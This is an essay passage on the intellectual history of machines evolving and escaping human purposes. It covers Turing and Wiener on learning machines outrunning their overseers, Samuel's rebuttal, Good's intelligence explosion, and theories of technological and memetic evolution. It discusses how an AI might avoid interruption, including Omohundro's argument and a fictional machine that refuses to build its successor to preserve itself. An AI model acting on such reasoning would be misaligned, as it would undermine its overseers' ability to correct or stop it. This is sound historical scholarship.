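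The experiments of the time supported the first step, that machines could reproduce and evolve. There was much less evidence for the second, that they could do so without humans. Barricelli's numbers, Langton's loops and Ray's programs all ran on computers that someone had supplied and could switch off. No digital organism had evolved the ability to obtain its own computer, and the tendency of digital evolution to stall gave reason to doubt that random errors would ever produce that ability. Self-modification offers another route, as in Campbell's story of machines that design their successors, because a machine that understood its own design would not have to wait for a useful random error.

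Even so, their advice to act early does not depend on how likely the second step is. As long as artificial organisms depend on people for computers, people can refuse to run the dangerous ones. If a lineage learned to find its own computers and power, as Marshall's machine digs its own coal, people could no longer stop it by refusing to run it.

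## The view that learning machines would escape human purposes

Refusing to run a dangerous machine works only if its owner can recognize the danger in time. From about 1950, thinking about machines that learn led several mathematicians to doubt that owners always could. Such a machine could become more capable than its makers without producing offspring, while running on their equipment and doing the task they had set.

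The British mathematician Alan Turing raised this possibility in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, citing Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

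The engines in *Erewhon* do not learn, so improvement comes only when better engines replace them. Turing's machines improve during their own lifetimes and never lose what they have learned, so a few of them could progress as far as Butler's engines would in many generations. But Turing moved very quickly from superior intelligence to control, whereas Butler's professor explained why owners would keep yielding to their machines.

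### A program that beat its programmer

By the end of the decade, Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, had programmed a computer to play checkers (draughts) and to improve with practice. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. He described Samuel's program several times and thought it supported Butler's view.

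By Wiener's account, the program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The score weighs several factors, such as the number of pieces on each side, their mobility and the squares they command. Wiener gave 10, 3 and 2 as possible weights for command, mobility and pieces, and 9, 4 and 4 as an alternative. If one move gains a point of command and another gains a point of mobility and two pieces, the program chooses the first move under the first set of weights, by 10 to 7, but the second move under the alternative set, by 12 to 9.

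A program with fixed weights will lose to the same trick every time. Samuel's program stopped playing now and then to go over the record of past games. Wiener explained in the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948) that it counted a win as 1 and a loss as 0, looked for the weights that best matched the factors to the results, and then resumed playing with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel. It was still clumsy at finishing off an opponent, because it used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full.

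In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener reported that Samuel, who was no expert at checkers, learned to beat his program again after some instruction and practice. Wiener still thought it important that the program had consistently beaten the man who wrote it for a time.

### Wiener's monkey's paw

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many had dismissed Butler's prediction because this belief seemed to imply that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. He wrote that Butler's machines had only had power, while the new ones could also do some thinking and could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

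Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver with good brakes will still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but no way of knowing that he should use it.

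The delay matters because the machine may be pursuing the wrong goal. Wiener's favourite illustration was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200. Soon a man arrives from the factory where their son works, tells them that machinery has killed their son, and offers them £200 from the company. They get what they asked for, but they had not thought to ask that their son should live. Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. If a general programs one to win a war game on points, it may find a policy that wins on points but destroys his own country. People who use a machine they cannot interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

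In this argument, serious harm requires both a badly stated purpose and a machine that acts too fast for people to notice the mistake and stop it. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained that people usually get what they want by checking how things are going and turning back when they go wrong, so they seldom have to say in advance exactly what they want. If nobody can inspect a machine until it has finished, they cannot turn back, and its designers have to foresee everything. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against known dangers but of very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised.

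Wiener therefore wanted people to stay involved in the process. A translating machine, for example, could offer several versions of each sentence and leave a human expert to choose among them. This would work where there is time for it. But a firm or an army that waits for the expert will be slower than one that doesn't, and by Butler's argument from competition it may have to stop waiting. Wiener also thought some people would hand dangerous decisions to machines to avoid being responsible for them.

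Wiener was less convincing when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and many Greek philosophers must have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. But those Greeks had wishes that differed from their masters', whereas the monkey's paw has no wishes and is dangerous because it does exactly what it is told. Wiener used both comparisons without distinguishing them, which left his argument open to Samuel's criticism.

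### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science*, which had published Wiener's article four months earlier. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that the machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's. Either the programmer specified them in advance, or they are "subsidiary intentions", which the machine derives from the programmer's intentions by following his rules. Samuel wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

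He gave his own program both the aim of winning and the procedure for changing its weights. If the program gave mobility more weight than he would have, it did so because his procedure, applied to the games it had played, showed that mobility helped to win. The program did not adopt a new goal, such as playing chess, or resist being switched off. Its victories over him were no more a rebellion than a crane's ability to lift more than the engineer who designed it. On this view, if a machine does harm, people should examine its instructions and blame whoever wrote them or chose to use them.

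Many people who knew computers thought that the machines could only follow instructions. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) explained that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program, and that someone has to tell it "not merely what to do, but how", in minute detail.

Wiener agreed that in one sense the designer had built in all of the program's intelligence, but he denied that the designer had foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty beating the program. Similarly, the axioms of geometry imply every theorem, but nobody can read the theorems off the axioms. The statistician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a program that had to prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Textbooks often draw an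 extra line down the middle, but the program simply compared the triangle AOB with the same triangle read backwards, BOA, and observed that the two match. Good said that some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have thought of. He also suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

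The weights in Samuel's checkers program depended on the games it had played, and so partly on its opponents as well as on Samuel. This hardly matters for a checkers program, but it would matter for a machine that learned from millions of strangers.

Samuel's argument is strong against the comparison with the Greek slave. Nothing in the checkers program suggests that a machine will develop a will of its own merely by learning, and a critic who thinks it will has to explain how. (The choice he offered between magic and determinism is less troubling than he supposed, since the professor in *Erewhon* had willingly chosen determinism, and so would many people who think that the brain is a kind of machine.) But his argument does not answer the comparison with the monkey's paw, because Wiener was worried about exactly the kind of machine that does only what its instructions imply.

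The weak point is the "subsidiary intentions". Even if a machine starts from a harmless aim and follows the programmer's rules correctly, it could derive an intention that the programmer might have forbidden had he thought of it. In checkers, a subsidiary intention can only be something like controlling the centre of the board. A machine with more freedom of action might find that it could do its job better if nobody interrupted it. Stephen Omohundro later argued that this follows from almost any aim.

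Wiener overstated what the checkers program showed. He wrote that learning machines like it "most definitely escape" the completely effective control of their makers. Samuel could not predict the program's moves, but he could stop it at any time, and he lost only some games to it. The program is good evidence that a machine can surprise its maker and outdo him at a task. Wiener relied on stories and imagined factories for the rest of his case, because in 1960 no learning machine was doing anything in which a surprise would do much harm.

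### Learning by individuals and by lineages

Wiener continued to consider reproduction when he took up learning. The 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* discusses both machines that learn and machines that make others in their own image. *God and Golem, Inc.* explains why he put the two together: an individual learns during its life, and a lineage also learns over many lives through natural selection. Wiener called this second process "phylogenetic learning" and based it on conditions close to the three that Lewontin set out a few years later.

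To show that machines could have heredity, he described a way of copying them that differs from von Neumann's. Von Neumann's machine needs a description of its parts. Wiener's method copies only what a machine does, and by a machine he meant any device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The parent is a "black box", whose contents nobody has to know. The offspring begins as a "white box", a set of standard devices with a dial on each to set how much it contributes to the total output. Both boxes receive the same random electrical noise. Wiener chose the standard devices so that, with noise as the input, the product of any two devices' outputs averages zero, while the square of any one device's output averages 1. Call these outputs *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The parent's output *y* is then some mixture of them:

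*y* = *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + *c*₃*w*₃ + …

To find *c*₁, the apparatus multiplies *y* by *w*₁ and averages the product over a long time. Every term except the first averages to zero, and the first averages to *c*₁. The apparatus sets the first dial to that value and sets the other dials the same way. The white box then responds to any signal much as the parent does, even if it looks completely different inside.

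The copying is never perfectly accurate, and each copy can serve as the pattern for another, so the copies vary and pass their variations on. Wiener's machines therefore have heredity and variation, but nothing makes one variant get copied more often than another, and someone has to keep supplying blank white boxes. He called his account an existence proof, and it is best read as one. Because the white box copies behaviour, it would presumably copy learned behaviour too, so a lineage of these machines could inherit what its ancestors had learned, as Lamarck thought animals did.

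Samuel's program learned by giving more weight to whatever went with winning, much as natural selection preserves whatever goes with leaving descendants. But the program needed hours instead of generations, and a person had chosen its standard of success. In this respect learning is more like breeding than natural selection. Breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the ones they wanted, and learning has the same drawback.

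### Good's intelligence explosion

Good drew a more dramatic conclusion from the progress of learning machines. He had described it by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI risk. The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

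Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design something better than itself, but his definition implies only that it is a better designer than any human. The first step is fairly easy to justify. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer with the same resources ought to be able to improve on their work.

An explosion requires this to happen many times, and the result depends on the size of each improvement. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, the latest machine after 50 generations is about 117 times as capable as the first. But if the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half as large as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, no machine in the series is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Good's premises are compatible with either result. How long each generation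 takes also matters, and Good did not work that out.

In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In a note he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would be too hard to organise, as some businesses and countries are, and whether it might become "mentally unbalanced". An editor of the volume added that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

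The argument also assumes that people can build the first such machine. Good expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child is taught. In 1962 he had proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a human baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but matching the baby Newton's would add only a small percentage to that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In 1965 he was more cautious and, as organism.earth quotes him, thought it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

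Good dealt with two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that at double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no calculation, but Bowden had certainly overlooked that a machine, unlike a human brain, can keep getting bigger. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This reply is sound, and it means that the machine does not need to reproduce, because it can become its own successor.

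Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is hard to meet because people would have to trust the machine's advice about controlling it, which they could safely do only if it were already under control. Wiener doubted that great intelligence and complete obedience could go together, and his monkey's paw example suggests that even an obedient machine might be unsafe. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He suggested that it might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative.

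Butler's and Marshall's machines can evolve only as a population, through selection. In Good's argument, a single machine that understands how it works can design better ones, as in Campbell's *The Last Evolution*. Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. Change could then be much faster, and people would have far fewer chances to correct it. Mill owners who dislike a loom can buy a different one next year, but the makers of the first ultraintelligent machine might not get to build another if it had the wrong purpose.

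In 1962 Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he presumed the machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. If they did not join, each would have a reason to redesign itself faster than its rival, and the kind of competition Butler described would resume without human owners.

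## The view that technology as a whole evolves

People would need existing computers, factories and power stations to build Good's ultraintelligent machine, and the machine would need them to build its successor. Some writers have therefore argued that technology evolves as a whole, meaning the entire stock of devices and methods from which people make new ones. Gray had compared living things with boats to explain Darwin's theory, whereas these writers used that theory, or something like it, to explain how boats and other technologies develop.

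### Basalla's artifacts

The historian George Basalla set out such a theory in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988). He likened each type of artifact, such as the hammer, to a species, and individual hammers to its members. He began with the vast diversity of things people make. In his theory, there is continuity because every new artifact builds on older ones. People introduce novelty for many reasons, including profit and play, and society then selects some variants and neglects the rest.

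Basalla used the idea of continuity to argue against the popular belief that lone geniuses such as Eli Whitney and Thomas Edison invent machines that owe little to the past. One of his examples, retold in the University of Houston's *Barbed Wire*, is the invention of barbed wire. Nineteenth-century farmers who crossed the Mississippi into the central plains had to keep free-running sheep and cattle off their land. Many planted hedges of Osage orange, a small Texan tree with straight twigs and long, sharp, evenly spaced thorns. In 1860 Texas shipped 10,000 bushels of its seed, enough for 60,000 miles of hedge. But a hedge took three years to grow, could not be moved afterwards, shaded the crops and sheltered vermin. Plain wire, which people had made since the Middle Ages, would not hold back a herd of cattle.

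In 1868 Michael Kelly of De Kalb, Illinois, filed the first workable patent for a wire with thorns. He threaded small metal blades onto one of two wires, twisted the wires together, and called the result a "thorny fence". He did not get it into production until 1876, and by then several other inventors in De Kalb had made their own imitations of thorn hedges. In 1880 the town produced eighty million pounds of barbed wire.

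This case supports Basalla well. The inventors combined things that farmers already knew, and farmers bought barbed wire because it suited them better than a hedge. The case also shows how loose his idea of descent is, since it allows a tree to count as a parent of barbed wire.

Whitney's cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, is a harder case for him. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* quotes the historian Angela Lakwete, who called the new gin of 1794 "as unexpected as it was unprecedented". Growers had used rollers for centuries and got enough fibre from them, but Whitney's gin worked on a different principle. A defender of continuity can reply that Whitney still worked with familiar parts on a familiar task, but any invention would count as continuous by that standard.

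Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, judged such theories by six principles of biological evolution. Three are close to Lewontin's conditions. The others are that genes carry inheritance, that mutation and recombination supply the variants, and that the process is blind. Basalla's theory matches only the first three, because people design the variants and choose among them. Brey therefore called it weakly analogous to biology. Lewontin's conditions are easier to meet because they include neither genes nor blindness.

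As Brey explains, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that techniques evolve, rather than objects, since a better way of washing one's hands may involve no new object. Mokyr compared techniques to an organism's visible traits and the knowledge behind them to its genes. For example, the old theory that bodily fluids called humours cause disease gave rise to the techniques of bleeding and purging. If a technique seems to work, people use it again and others learn it. The comparison with genes is imperfect, because people can learn a technique without knowing why it works, whereas an animal carries the genes for its own traits.

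### Arthur's building blocks

W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, agreed that existing technologies improve through variation and selection, but he did not think this explained where radically new ones come from. His *Where Darwin doesn't fit* gives the example of the jet engine, which did not arise from a steady accumulation of changes to the piston engine. He proposed two other sources of new technologies in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009). People combine existing technologies into new ones, some of which become building blocks for others. Occasionally they also put a newly discovered natural phenomenon to use, which adds more building blocks.

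The history of radio shows how combinations accumulate. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier let them build an oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and with both they could build a mixer, which shifts a signal's frequency. Those parts went into radio transmitters and receivers, which made broadcasting possible.

*The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak 2004; published in *Complexity* in 2006) tells this story and then describes an experiment to see how far such a process can go. The technologies were logic circuits, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Arthur and Polak usually started with a single type of circuit, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. They also drew up a list of needs, which ranged from simple negation to adding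 two eight-digit binary numbers. For each need, a table gave the correct output for every possible input.

At each step the computer chose between 2 and 12 components, wired them together at random and tested the result. It kept a new circuit that came closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit did, or that did the same job as an existing one at lower cost. The new circuit then replaced the old one wherever the old one was used, and became available as a component. For example, a NAND gate with the same signal on both inputs gives negation, and a NAND gate followed by negation gives AND.

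Within 250,000 steps, different runs produced circuits that could add four-digit binary numbers, compare three-digit ones, or combine eight inputs at once. With a shorter list of needs, chosen for their usefulness in addition, the computer built an eight-digit adder within 64,000 steps. Random wiring alone would have had practically no chance of finding it. A circuit with *n* inputs has 2^*n* possible input patterns, and if it has *m* outputs, it can respond to each pattern in 2^*m* ways. The number of different functions is therefore

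(2^*m*)^(2^*n*).

An eight-digit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so it is one of (2^9)^(2^16) functions, which is more than 10^177,554.

The computer built its complex circuits from simpler ones. The most important was the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column. A chain of full adders can add numbers of any length. When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the list of needs, the computer failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps, because it lacked the building blocks. Partly correct circuits also helped. One got the two higher digits of a sum right but the lowest wrong, and correcting that error later produced a working two-digit adder.

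The intermediate needs also had to help in meeting harder ones. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random functions of the same size, the computer did worse, and it often could not produce complicated random functions. It did best where it could meet a harder need by repeating the solution to an easier one. A broad list of needs slowed it down, and some runs took more than 675,000 steps to produce a four-digit adder.

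This is good evidence that random combination can produce complicated devices if simpler ones are useful along the way. Biologists had found the same for digital organisms. Ray's programs had no such list, however, whereas Arthur and Polak had in effect supplied the intermediate steps towards their complicated circuits. They acknowledged that they would have preferred an artificial world whose inhabitants generated the needs. Outside a computer, technologies create new needs, as cars created a need for petrol stations. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, take this further by modelling how a society's technology interacts with its whole collection of needs, problems and goals.

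### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired* magazine, used the name "technium" in *What Technology Wants* (2010) for the worldwide system of technologies that sustain and reinforce one another. He called it the seventh kingdom of life. By its "wants" he meant the directions in which it tends to develop, such as towards greater complexity and efficiency, much as a gardener might say that a plant wants light.

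Kelly thought that if history started again, much the same inventions would appear in roughly the same order. He argued that once the supporting technologies exist, if one inventor does not take the next step, another will. He applied this to the laser and the steam turbine, but not to the design of a particular laser or the dimensions of a particular turbine. On his website, The Technium, Kelly distinguishes two senses of "inevitable". In the weaker sense, somebody will eventually build a prototype of anything that can be built, including a jetpack. In the stronger sense, the technology must also come into wide use.

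Kelly's main evidence is simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and several people in De Kalb invented barbed wire, though the neighbours may have copied one another. Kelly also cites the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined several lists of such coincidences and examined how many people had made each of 1,546 inventions and discoveries. Kelly concludes that inventors are nearly interchangeable.

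These coincidences are weaker evidence for inevitability than they look. Suppose that over some period each possible invention has one successful inventor on average, and that inventors succeed independently of one another. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for such chance events, 37% of inventions would have no inventor, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more. About a quarter would therefore have at least two inventors, even though more than a third would not be made in that period. Lists of simultaneous inventions necessarily omit the missed ones. Someone might make those later, but then chance would affect the order in which inventions arrive. The order also varied from run to run in Arthur and Polak's experiment.

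Several reviewers objected to Kelly's determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people decide. *American Scientist* describes inventions in his account as close to Platonic forms, ideal designs that exist before anyone finds them. Another review, also titled *What Technology Wants*, adds that he based the technium on a view of progress in biological evolution that he conceded was unorthodox.

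Kelly answered that people cannot stop new technologies but that "the character of each technology is up to us". *What Technology Wants* argues that people should test new technologies and redirect the harmful ones rather than ban them. This is a substantial concession, because even if physicists were bound to discover nuclear fission, governments did not have to build tens of thousands of bombs. But Kelly needed to explain why people who cannot refuse a technology could still shape it. If competition forces a manufacturer to adopt a machine, as Butler argued, it may also force him to adopt the most profitable version.

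Kelly also wrote that technology wants what people want, and that each invention has an inherent good for people to develop. Nothing in the theory of combination supports this. Schuster (2006), the editor of *Complexity*, wrote in the same issue as Arthur and Polak's paper that innovation can relieve a plague or lead to an especially nasty bomb.

### Lem's two evolutions

Stanisław Lem worked out the parallel with biology in more detail than Kelly did, but trusted it less, in *Summa Technologiae*, published in 1964, the same year as *The Invincible*. A new kind of machine, like a new species, tends to start out small and clumsy and to resemble what came before it. The first cars looked like coaches, as the first amphibians looked like fish. A successful type then branches into specialised forms, as the car did into the bus, the truck and the fire engine. A declining type may produce giants,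 and Lem compared the last zeppelins to the great dinosaurs. He also compared the chrome on cars to the peacock's tail, because fashion can preserve a useless feature just as mate choice can.

The differences interested Lem at least as much. Engineers can abandon a faulty design and start again from new principles, but natural selection cannot, because each change has to serve the creature's immediate needs. Theory also lets engineers skip many failures. Lem wrote that the Germans found the shape of the V2 rocket by testing many models in a wind tunnel, which the right formula would have made unnecessary. Edison and other nineteenth-century inventors worked by trial and error, somewhat as natural selection does, but Lem thought nobody could build an atomic reactor that way. If he was right, the comparison with biology becomes less accurate as knowledge grows.

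Lem was also something of a determinist, but a gloomier one than Kelly. He wrote that a civilisation acts as it has to rather than as it wants to, and that nobody had planned its course until at least the end of the nineteenth century. He hoped that societies could gain more freedom by meeting their basic needs, but expected their options always to be limited. He also warned that technology shapes people's moral views, so they cannot judge it by fixed, independent standards.

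### Mergers, foresight and revivals

Critics of the analogy can point out, as Basalla admitted, that types of artifact combine easily, whereas species usually do not interbreed. Barbed wire has a hedge and a wire fence among its ancestors, and a circuit in Arthur and Polak's experiment could have a dozen parents. Defenders can answer that mergers are compatible with evolution, since bacteria exchange genes and plants often hybridise. But mergers make Lewontin's conditions harder to check. If a device takes its parts from all over technology, it is unclear which population it belongs to and which parent it should resemble. Arthur accepted this and said that his two mechanisms were "not at all Darwinian".

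Inventors also vary their designs with a purpose in mind. Basalla replied that technology resembles breeding more than natural selection. That explains why people do the selecting, but breeders mostly wait for useful variations to appear, while Michael Kelly made his on purpose. A better reply is that inventors seldom foresee much beyond the device they are working on. The inventors in De Kalb meant barbed wire to keep cattle off farms, and a few decades later armies were stringing it in front of their trenches. Arthur and Polak also granted that inventors rarely combine parts at random, but pointed out that some chemists make large numbers of random combinations and test them for usefulness.

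Unlike extinct species, abandoned designs sometimes come back. Electric cars were common in American cities around 1900, had almost disappeared by the 1930s, and are common again today. Mokyr's theory explains this better than Basalla's, because knowledge can survive in books and drawings after the objects are gone.

### What these writers left out of Butler

Basalla, Arthur and Kelly all dropped Butler's claim that machines will displace humans. In Basalla's theory, people make the variants and select among them, so artifacts displace only other artifacts. Arthur and Polak wrote that technology creates itself, but only if "we bracket the human activities that create new technologies". Those activities were Butler's main subject, because he wanted to know whether people could ever stop creating new technologies. Kelly agreed with Butler that people could not stop, but he attributed this to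 the state of existing technology rather than to competition between owners, and it did not alarm him.

Lem's view is harder to classify. He asked whether automation would end with technology removing humans from its territory, but he dismissed a synthetic civilisation that left people nothing to do as a fiction. He expected machines cleverer than their designers, but added that "cleverer" does not yet mean "rebellious". Yet his publisher describes the book as concluding that technology will outlive humanity. He also imagined people eventually giving up their bodies for a better design, an idea closer to Bernal's than to Butler's.

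None of these theories gives a reason to think humans are safe from displacement. In Arthur and Polak's experiment, a circuit drops out when it meets no need and no other circuit uses it. Horses similarly dropped out of transport when engines replaced them, and human workers are also parts of the system that makes and runs machines. In these theories, people differ from horses because technology has to meet human needs, but the theorists took for granted that it always would.

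## The view that ideas and data are replicators

Basalla, Arthur and Kelly assumed that technologies spread because they meet human needs. Other writers treat ideas, and more recently computer data, as replicators, meaning things whose traits affect how often they are copied. On this view, something can spread without benefiting anyone. A rumour can even spread widely while harming the people who repeat it, and in principle a computer file can do the same to the people who copy it.

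### Darwinism without genes

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell applied Darwin's theory to thought. He argued that people make discoveries by blind variation and selective retention, meaning they try ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. A blind search can still be systematic rather than random. Someone who tries ten unlabelled keys in a lock from left to right is searching blindly, because the order has nothing to do with which key fits.

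Someone who has found the right key by trial and error will reach for it at once the next day, and much problem-solving likewise relies on what people already know. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a text that follows Campbell, answers that such knowledge came from earlier trial and error. This is clearly true of the keys. For an engineer designing a bridge, it is closer to an assumption, since nobody could trace all the physics she knows back to other people's trial and error. The psychologist Dean Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, observed that more than half a century of argument had not settled the matter, perhaps because neither side had properly defined "creativity" or "blindness".

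In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued that evolution must follow wherever information is copied with variation and selection. He thought Darwinism "too big a theory to be confined to the narrow context of the gene". His second example, after the gene, was the meme, which is anything people copy by imitating one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots.

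Dawkins later argued in "Universal Darwinism", his chapter in *Evolution from Molecules to Men* (Bendall, 1983), that natural selection is the only known natural process that can produce complicated things that work, such as eyes. He concluded that complex life on any planet must have come from it. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, argues that even if other aliens designed a group of intelligent aliens, the first designers almost certainly evolved.

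In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure whose steps need no intelligence and whose result does not depend on the material used to carry them out. Just as long division works in pencil or chalk, selection could work on genes, gossip or computer files.

The algorithm guarantees only that variants which get copied more often become more common. Dawkins sometimes claimed more. In September 2026 he told an audience in Seoul, "Whenever a self-replicating entity exists, Darwinian selection inevitably follows," according to Thu Vân's *AI may one day carry torch of human culture, says Richard Dawkins*. But Langton's loops replicate without evolving, and Ray's programs evolved mostly by becoming shorter.

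Dawkins also distinguished the replicator from its vehicle, the body or device that carries it. Genes are replicators, and a dog is a vehicle for its genes. The British psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *Gene and Meme* (2024), gives the example of a film on disc. The factory makes every disc from one original, so a scratch on one customer's disc is never copied to anyone else's. Von Neumann had made the same distinction between a damaged screw in a machine and an error in the machine's description. If the distinction holds for computers, the information a computer once carried could go on evolving elsewhere after that computer has been thrown away.

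### A chain message

Suppose an email threatens bad luck to anyone who does not send it to ten friends. The text is the replicator, and the phones and servers that hold it are its vehicles. The text varies when people rewrite it, for example by replacing the threat with an appeal on behalf of a sick child. Recipients select which versions spread by forwarding or deleting them.

Say that 8% of recipients forward the threat and 12% forward the appeal, each to ten new people. Every 100 people who receive the threat then pass it to 80 more, while every 100 who receive the appeal pass it to 120. If 1,000 people start with the threat and only 10 with the appeal, the numbers who receive each version 20 rounds later are

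1,000 × 0.8^20 ≈ 12 for the threat, and 10 × 1.2^20 ≈ 383 for the appeal.

The child does not have to exist, and nobody has to gain from the message. Its readers make every choice, but like Darwin's dog owners, they do not intend the long-run result.

Dennett thought the important question about any such process was who benefits. Blackmore describes how Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry asked this about the European witch persecutions, which killed an estimated forty to fifty thousand people. They found that in the German city of Trier the persecutors made no money from the trials, which were slow and expensive and brought misery to the whole community. They concluded that beliefs about pacts with the Devil and flights to witches' gatherings had evolved in ways that kept the hunts going, though nobody had designed them to do so. Even if the judges were simply afraid of witches, as a historian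 might reply, Hofhuis and Boudry could still ask why such a frightening version of the belief had spread instead of a milder one.

### Objections to memes

Critics complain that memes have no clear unit. In the chain message, the meme might be the whole text, the sick child, or the instruction to send it to ten friends, which appears in both versions. The philosopher Mary Midgley objected that thought does not divide into discrete units. Dennett answered that the unit is the smallest element that copies itself reliably and often, and that its size can vary. By this definition, both the first four notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and the whole symphony are memes.

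Blackmore goes further and counts whatever people copy as a meme, so memes exist by definition. Kate Distin, who defends memetics, warns in *The Selfish Meme* that it could be reduced to the trivial statement that some ideas survive and others disappear. To avoid this, memetics has to explain something that its rivals cannot. According to its main rival, the theory of gene-culture coevolution, culture is an adaptation that ultimately serves human genes. Blackmore points to birth control, which spreads although it works directly against those genes. This is a difficulty for the rival theory but hardly refutes it, because an ability can be useful overall and still have some harmful results.

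The French anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more serious difficulty in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that people can produce a chain of nearly identical items, each causing the next, without any item inheriting its form from the one before. In his example, as Blackmore describes it, two drawings pass along a line of people, each of whom copies the previous person's version. A scribble gets steadily less like the original, but a slightly uneven five-pointed star stays a star because everyone already knows how to draw one. In Sperber's view, the earlier drawing only prompts people to produce a star of their own, much as one person's laugh sets off another's.

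Dawkins saw the same stars as evidence of accurate copying, because familiar shapes let people correct small errors. Boudry proposed a test to separate the two cases. A message has replicated if the receiver learns something new from it, even if she needed a lot of prior knowledge to understand it. Someone who retells the appeal for the sick child from memory has probably copied the child's name and filled in the rest from other sad stories.

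Experiments with children also count against Sperber, up to a point. Researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, using some actions that helped and some that did nothing. Both copied the demonstration fairly closely when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees dropped the useless actions, but the children kept copying them. The children could see which actions were needed, so they were not just working out their own way to the reward. Blackmore argues that memes depend on such indiscriminate copying. Other researchers suggest that children copy in order to get along with the demonstrator, which would make the habit useful to the child as well.

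Sperber uses the term "cultural attractor" for a form towards which people's versions of an idea drift. When Dennett spoke in Paris in December 2012, Sperber proposed ending the dispute by calling these attractors memes. *Daniel Dennett* (2013), a blog post about the talk, rightly objects that an attractor is where copies tend to end up, whereas a meme is what people copy. The difference matters for the question of control because, if minds keep pulling ideas back to the same few forms, culture depends more on human psychology and less on competition among ideas.

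Memetics did not prosper as a science. Science and Culture Today's *Decline and Fall of Dawkins's Meme Concept* (2026) reports that the *Journal of Memetics* ceased publication in 2005. The outlet promotes intelligent design, so it is not a neutral judge of Darwinian theories, but Blackmore herself concedes that research made very little progress for decades. She thinks studies of internet memes have since revived it. Those studies have revived the word "meme", but they can examine how a joke spreads online without assuming that the joke is a replicator with interests of its own.

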